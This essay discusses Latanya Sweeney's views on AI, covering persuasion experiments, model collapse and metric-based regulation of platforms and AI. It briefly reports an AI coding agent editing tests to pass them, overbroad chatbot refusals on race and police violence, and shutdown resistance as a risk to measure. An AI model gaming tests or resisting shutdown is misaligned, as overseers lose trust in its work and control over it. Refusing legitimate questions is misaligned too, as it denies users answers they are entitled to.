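Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), had Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump about two months before the 2024 presidential election. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect measured for video ads in earlier elections. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about 10 points.

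Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested Sweeney's specific worry, though not with her in mind. They had 19 language models try to persuade nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a percentage point. Training a model for persuasion, or telling it to fill its arguments with facts and evidence, increased it much more. But the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

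So Sweeney seems to have been wrong about tailoring and right to connect persuasion with falsehood. A campaign could give everyone the same fluent chatbot, without needing a file on each voter, and the chatbot would produce many claims, some of them untrue.

These experiments did not test the hardest step, which is getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot. The participants had agreed to take part and sat through a conversation about politics, which few voters would do with such a chatbot. Simon and Altay's point about reaching people therefore still holds. It would be weaker for a slanted general-purpose assistant, because people already consult such assistants every day.

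Simon and Altay also worry that attention to AI distracts from more pressing threats to democracy, and they list voter disenfranchisement first. Sweeney was working on that problem in the year of the supposed AI election, texting voters whose registrations were at risk. By their reasoning, that work addressed a bigger danger than the one she described to the panel.

### When models learn from models

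On May 1, 2024, Sweeney told a symposium on AI held by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that this was "a pivotal moment for all of us in society", according to Harvard Magazine's *AI @ Harvard*. While moderating a panel on original scholarship, she asked people to picture the internet in three to five years, when AI companies would still be collecting text from it to train language models, but most of that text would have been written by language models. Harvard Gazette's *What is 'original scholarship' in the age of AI?* describes the scenario but doesn't report what she thought would follow.

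One worry is that each new model would copy its predecessors' mistakes and lose some of the variety of human writing. Suppose that 60 percent of pages about an event give one explanation, 30 percent give a second and 10 percent give a third. A model trained on these pages leans towards the more common explanations, writing each in proportion to the square of its share. It also adds an error to 5 percent of the correct pages and never fixes an existing one. Each later model does the same, training only on the previous model's pages. These numbers are invented and aren't Sweeney's.

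| Text | First explanation | Second | Third | Pages with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| First model | 78% | 20% | 2% | 5% |
| Second model | 94% | 6% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Third model | 99.6% | 0.4% | almost none | 14% |

After three rounds, the minority explanations have almost disappeared, though nobody decided that they were wrong. Even a model with no preference for the common version would lose some information by chance. If one page in 1,000 mentions a fact, a random sample of 1,000 pages has a 37 percent chance of missing it, and a later model trained on that sample can't learn the fact from it.

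If half of every training set remains the original human text, the third explanation always makes up at least 5 percent of a model's training text, and the errors level off at just under 10 percent. The result depends almost entirely on whether the new text replaces the old text or is added to it.

Shumailov and colleagues found the same in real models in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a series of small language models, each on the output of the one before. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

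A month before Sweeney's symposium, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) compared what happens when new data replace the old data in each round and when they are added to it. In a simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow by the same amount each round without limit, but if the data accumulate, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-round level. The paper's experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same pattern.

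That doesn't make machine-written text harmless. Dohmatob and colleagues, in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), showed that as little as 1 percent of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The source of the text matters less if someone checks it. Feng and colleagues, in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), found that discarding the bad output before training can prevent the decline. Checking a computer program is easy, because it either passes its tests or doesn't, but checking a historical essay is much harder.

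Sweeney's premise is well on its way to coming true. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated in 2025 that AI was producing about half of new English-language articles on the web, though the share had stopped climbing. The estimate is rough because software that detects AI writing makes mistakes, and new articles are only part of what is online. The three to five years she gave end between 2027 and 2029, and the models have not declined so far. At the 2026 museum debate, Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said the latest systems could "genuinely be competent research assistants". Companies still have the older human text, and they choose what to train on.

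More human text would help too. The economist Melissa Dell, one of Sweeney's panelists, worried that language models would repeat existing information without citing sources. She wanted to open up the material in Harvard's Widener Library and its offsite storage, and said the main obstacle was legal.

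## Her case for regulation by goals and metrics, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Sweeney was a guest on Possible, a technology podcast hosted by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger. She argued that government should set goals and metrics for AI rather than prescriptive rules, according to an automated summary of the episode, *Latanya Sweeney on AI, trust, and privacy* (2025). Under such a law, the government decides what outcome it requires and how to measure it, and the company decides how to achieve it. Sweeney had expected more from the market four years earlier.

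### Goals instead of instructions

For the phone signal that Sweeney worked on at the Federal Trade Commission, a prescriptive rule might require manufacturers to change a phone's Wi-Fi identifier every ten minutes. A rule based on goals might require that shops be unable to recognize more than 1 percent of returning phones. The prescriptive rule is easier to check, but it stops working once shops learn to recognize phones by some other signal. The goal-based rule covers any signal, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.

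The federal health privacy rule, which her Weld experiment influenced, contains both approaches. Its Safe Harbor provision lists the details a publisher must remove. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identifying anyone is "very small". This second option leaves more useful detail in the data, but the rule doesn't set a number for "very small", as Sweeney's approach would require, so two experts can disagree about what qualifies.

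According to the summary, she also says that lawmakers need to understand technology, and one chapter of the episode covers making technological literacy a federal priority. Lawmakers need less technical knowledge to set goals than to write technical instructions, since a senator can decide that people shouldn't see death threats in a news feed without knowing how the feed ranks posts. But someone in government has to be able to tell whether a company can cheat on a measure. The Office of Technology Assessment used to advise Congress on this kind of question, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995.

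The interview also covered historical divisions among AI researchers and the longing for humanlike machines (a "cultural dream" in the chapter list of Possible). One of the oldest divisions is between researchers who wrote out rules for a machine to reason with and those who had it learn from data. A law based on goals doesn't depend on who was right. Under such a law, a program that screens job applicants has to treat them fairly whether a person wrote its rules or it learned them from old hiring decisions, and however human it seems.

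### Content moderation, worked through

Sweeney's main example of where metrics are needed was content moderation, a platform's decisions about which posts to remove or restrict. She had worked on it before. *Publications* lists her 2024 technical report, *Content Moderation for JoinU*, and a book, *In Technology We Trust*, that a publisher has accepted.

She described a related problem with language models on March 17, 2026, at the American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026). When ChatGPT became popular, she and her students spent a semester questioning it and found its answers racist and sexist. OpenAI added a filter, which she said went too far, so that the chatbot would not answer questions about police violence against Black people. She gave no figures, and the models have changed many times since, but her example shows why one measure is rarely enough.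 If a regulator counts only offensive answers, a chatbot can score well by refusing to discuss race. Measuring only truthfulness, another subject of the podcast interview, has the same flaw, because a model can avoid false statements by refusing every question.

Here is a possible rule for a social media platform, with invented numbers. It concerns threats of violence because the First Amendment would prevent the US government from setting limits on most lawful speech.

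| | Threats that people see | Posts wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Users rarely see threats of violence | The platform rarely removes harmless posts as threats |
| Measure | Threats per 10,000 views | Share of removed posts that were not threats |
| Quarterly sample | 400,000 random views | 2,000 random removals |
| Threshold | 5 | 10% |
| Result | 248 threats, or 6.2 per 10,000 | 340 posts, or 17% |
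| Range allowing for chance | 5.4 to 7.0 | 15.4% to 18.6% |
| Penalty | $10 million per full 0.1 over the threshold | $10 million per full percentage point over |

The regulator calculates the fine from the low end of each range to be fair to the company, which comes to $40 million for the threats and $50 million for the wrongful removals. The company can then hire more moderators, write better software, or slow the spread of posts from new accounts. A cheaper method that works would save it money, which is presumably how the metrics in the summary "incentivize responsible innovation".

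A smaller sample would have made the result less certain. If the auditor had found 62 threats in only 100,000 views, the rate would have been the same, but the range would have run from 4.7 to 7.7. The company could have argued that it was under the limit and merely unlucky. Reviewing 400,000 views at 30 seconds each takes about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of one person's work, which a large platform can easily afford.

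Mistakes by the reviewers are a bigger problem. If they wrongly label one harmless view in 1,000 as a threat, they add about 400 false threats to the 248 real ones. A second reviewer would therefore have to confirm every threat. Even that helps less with ambiguous posts, because both reviewers are likely to make the same mistake.

The choice of measure can also make a platform look much better than it is. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. In one, staff estimated that the company acted on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate speech on its platform. Facebook had publicly emphasized that, of the hate speech it removed, its software caught about 97 percent before any user reported it. Both figures can be true. If users publish 10,000 hateful posts and the company removes 400, including 388 that its software found first, then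 the software caught 97 percent of the removed posts, but 96 percent of all the hateful posts are still up. Sweeney's lab keeps the leaked documents in FBarchive, a searchable collection for researchers.

### Cheating, missing data and harms nobody can count

When companies can be fined for missing a numerical target, they have a reason to improve the measurement without fixing the problem. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to keep certain pollutants below a limit in a laboratory test, so the company wrote software that recognized the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while it was running. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. In the debate transcript from the American Museum of Natural History, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar example from AI. He says that when Anthropic's Claude Code was asked to write a program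 that passed certain tests, it would sometimes edit the tests to make them easier.

But the Volkswagen case also supports Sweeney's argument. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real roads, and regulators could punish the company because it had exceeded a legal limit. An auditor could similarly check a platform by sampling what users actually saw, on dates the company doesn't know in advance. The company could still steer threats into private messages, which the auditor doesn't check, so the regulator would have to revise the measure from time to time.

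Getting the data is harder. Sweeney told the museum audience that her colleagues at the Federal Trade Commission were superb at protecting consumers in physical shops, but that their ability to test and regulate online was "totally non-existent". That is an exaggeration, since the commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for violating users' privacy. But the case partly supports her point, because the commission opened its investigation only after journalists and a former insider had exposed how the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica got hold of users' data.

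She thinks the companies should do the testing, since they have access to the technology and her unpaid undergraduates have found faults in it from outside. "You're telling me they can't run these same experiments?" she asked. Companies can run them, but a company that grades itself will be tempted to choose a flattering measure, as Facebook did, so someone else should draw the sample. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to pay for annual independent audits and to give approved researchers access to data, so outside sampling is at least legally possible.

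Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told Sweeney that the press pillories AI companies for every fault, and that the companies do fix them. He asked for an example of a fault that had persisted, and she named Facebook's housing ads. She said Facebook had promised a repair after Congress got involved, and that a few months later her students showed the repair was worse than the original. She overstated the original problem when she said that people of a particular race "only saw ads that were at a disadvantage", because researchers had found a skew and not a complete separation. Schmidt also complained that he had been talking about language models, not ad systems. A fixed measure would still help settle this sort of dispute. If Facebook had been obliged to publish the size of the skew before and after the repair, people could have compared the two without relying on Facebook's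 assurances or her students' findings.

Schmidt and Soares disagreed about most things that evening, but both said that companies can't test everything in advance because new abilities emerge as models grow. Sweeney replied that "people build technologies all the time with warranties and compliance statements". She is right about harms that a law already names. Before selling a hiring tool, a company can run thousands of pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, and see whom it rejects. Sweeney asked, "Can the AI at least not break the law?" She wants sellers to show that hiring tools comply with employment law and that credit decision tools comply with credit law.

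Schmidt and Soares are right about abilities nobody has thought to test. An outcome measure has an advantage here because the regulator can keep using it after release. It will show a rise in threats whether or not anyone predicted the cause. This works only for harms that society can tolerate long enough to count.

Nobody knows how to measure some harms. Sweeney said in the debate that democracy and people's ability to understand truthful information are at stake. A regulator could survey people's trust in the news every year, but if trust fell, the regulator could not tell how much of the fall one company had caused, and so could not fine anyone. It could instead count something closer to the product, such as how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer about where to vote. This seems to be the best available reply, but companies will spend their effort on whatever carries a fine and may neglect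 the rest.

The EU's AI Act mixes goals with instructions. In "high-risk" uses such as hiring, a system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is a goal without a number. Companies must also keep logs, write technical documentation and arrange for human oversight, which are closer to instructions. The law leaves much of the detail to technical standards, and delays in producing them were one reason the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. Sweeney's version would replace "appropriate" with a figure. The European delay suggests that agreeing on figures could also be slow, which would be a problem for a proposal meant to help government keep up with technology.

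### Pooling data without showing it

Small companies, unlike large ones, usually lack the data to build their own AI tools. In *Trustworthy AI Data Communities (AI-DCs)* (2025), Sweeney, Barker and Shank propose a way for small firms to combine their data. Their example is American manufacturing, where about 74 percent of firms have fewer than 20 employees. One workshop's machines may break down too rarely for software to learn the warning signs, but combined data from a hundred workshops might include enough breakdowns.

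In an AI Data Community, manufacturers contribute data and describe a problem, such as unplanned downtime. Researchers use the data to develop a solution, and commercial providers turn it into a reliable product, which they sell back to the manufacturers with training and support. The manufacturers' new data and problems then start the next round. The community would run on MyDataCan, her lab's private storage system, with each firm deciding case by case what to share. The authors think a shared database alone would not be enough, because a small firm needs a working tool more than access to data.

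Competitors will not want to show each other their books. One of the paper's examples is a group of manufacturers that want to know the gap between men's and women's pay across all their firms, without any of them revealing its own salaries. Each firm gets a virtual machine, which is a separate simulated computer in the cloud. The machine breaks the firm's figures into random fragments, keeps some and sends the others to the other firms' machines. Each machine then adds up the fragments it holds and passes on only the sum. Here is an invented example with three firms, in thousands of dollars of women's pay:

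| | Machine A holds | Machine B holds | Machine C holds | Firm's true total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments from firm A | 70 | 250 | −120 | 200 |
| Fragments from firm B | 90 | 400 | −190 | 300 |
| Fragments from firm C | 510 | −60 | −50 | 400 |
| Sum | 670 | 590 | −360 | 900 |

The reporting machine receives only the bottom row. It adds 670, 590 and −360 to get 900, the correct total, though none of the three sums resembles any firm's payroll. If the firms count their female employees in the same way and get 15, the average is $60,000. They then repeat the process for men. Companies in Boston had already used the method to study their own pay gap.

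Even if the software works correctly, firms A and B can share their figures, subtract the 500 they paid from the total of 900, and work out that firm C paid 400. This is harder when there are more members. The method also can't detect a firm that enters false salaries.

For data covered by privacy laws, Sweeney and colleagues use colored tags, from blue for public information to crimson for data whose release could be catastrophic. In their example, a maker of hospital equipment combines its machine readings with patients' records. The records carry a red tag, so the system blocks sharing of the combined file. The company then uses an app to produce an anonymous version with a green tag, which anyone can download after confirming an email address. Firms that don't want to share any data can each train an AI model on their own machines and merge the models.

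The system described here is a design. The paper calls its setting for manufacturers "hypothetical" and names the firms in its examples Amfg and Bmfg. Its diagrams show the costs of preparing data disappearing, but somebody would have to pay the researchers and run the servers. The paper also mentions Gaia-X, a similar European project that has suffered long delays despite French and German backing. Persuading several hundred small manufacturers to join is probably harder than the cryptography.

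Some of the same techniques might help a regulator. The paper describes a maker of car parts that encrypts its quality records and lets an outside auditor calculate averages and compliance rates without seeing the records. If platforms were audited this way, they could no longer object that an audit would expose their users or trade secrets. But in the paper's version, the company both supplies the data and decrypts the auditor's report. A company facing a fine could cheat at either step, so the regulator would need its own key to the result and a way to check that the records are real.

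### Whistleblowers

When a company hides its numbers, an employee may still reveal them, as Haugen did. MyPrivacyPolls, another of Sweeney's projects, lets whistleblowers share information anonymously. The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research center, says the platform is meant to raise the alarm about unsafe or unjust data practices. According to the Harvard Gazette, TIME named Sweeney one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2025 and highlighted MyPrivacyPolls among her recent projects.

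The Gazette also overstates her role by crediting her with being the first to identify algorithmic bias. In the 1980s, British investigators found that a London medical school's admissions software marked down women and applicants with non-European names.

Anonymous reports are difficult to check, and Haugen was persuasive partly because she brought documents and eventually gave her name. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee. If only four people attended a meeting, a detailed account of it narrows the source to those four, however well the platform protects the sender's identity. Such reports are probably most useful for helping auditors decide where to look.

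### Catastrophic risk and AI agents

Soares had come to the museum to argue that companies are racing to build AI smarter than any human, that nobody knows how to give such a system the right goals, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing the wrong ones. He wanted a treaty to stop the race. Sweeney acknowledged questions about "existential harms in the future" but said that "there are a lot of harms happening right now". She didn't say how likely she thinks extinction is or whether she accepts any of his argument. She gave priority to present harms without dismissing the danger, whereas Callison-Burch, also on the panel, called the idea of a killer machine "speculative fiction".

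When Neil deGrasse Tyson asked Sweeney to imagine an AI with agency that satisfied all her concerns, she said that a product exists to make money, so one has to ask what the company is selling it for and have the company show that it obeys the laws for that use. This is a good question to ask about a hiring tool, but it does not address Soares's worry about a system that does something its maker never intended and would not have profited from.

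Metrics are also a poor fit for that worry. A regulator can fine a platform for 6.2 threats per 10,000 views and check again next quarter, but it can't wait for an extinction before acting. It would have to measure warning signs, such as how often a model tampers with its tests or resists being shut down, and set thresholds before anyone knew what levels were dangerous. Soares doubted that such measurements are enough. He compared AI companies' safety work to a nuclear plant with one team trying to work out what is happening inside the reactor and another measuring whether it is currently exploding.

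Sweeney was optimistic about the AI agents she would like to see by 2030, which would know her preferences, negotiate purchases for her and represent her in meetings, so that she could be in several places at once. She was "fine with that", provided that each agent comes with a warranty and a compliance statement, as a household appliance does. Tyson compared this to the safety certificates that Underwriters Laboratories issues for appliances. Her earlier warranty proposal left open who would do the checking, and an independent laboratory of that kind could do it. But agents, unlike appliances, would need repeated testing, because AI companies replace their models every three or four months, according to Schmidt.
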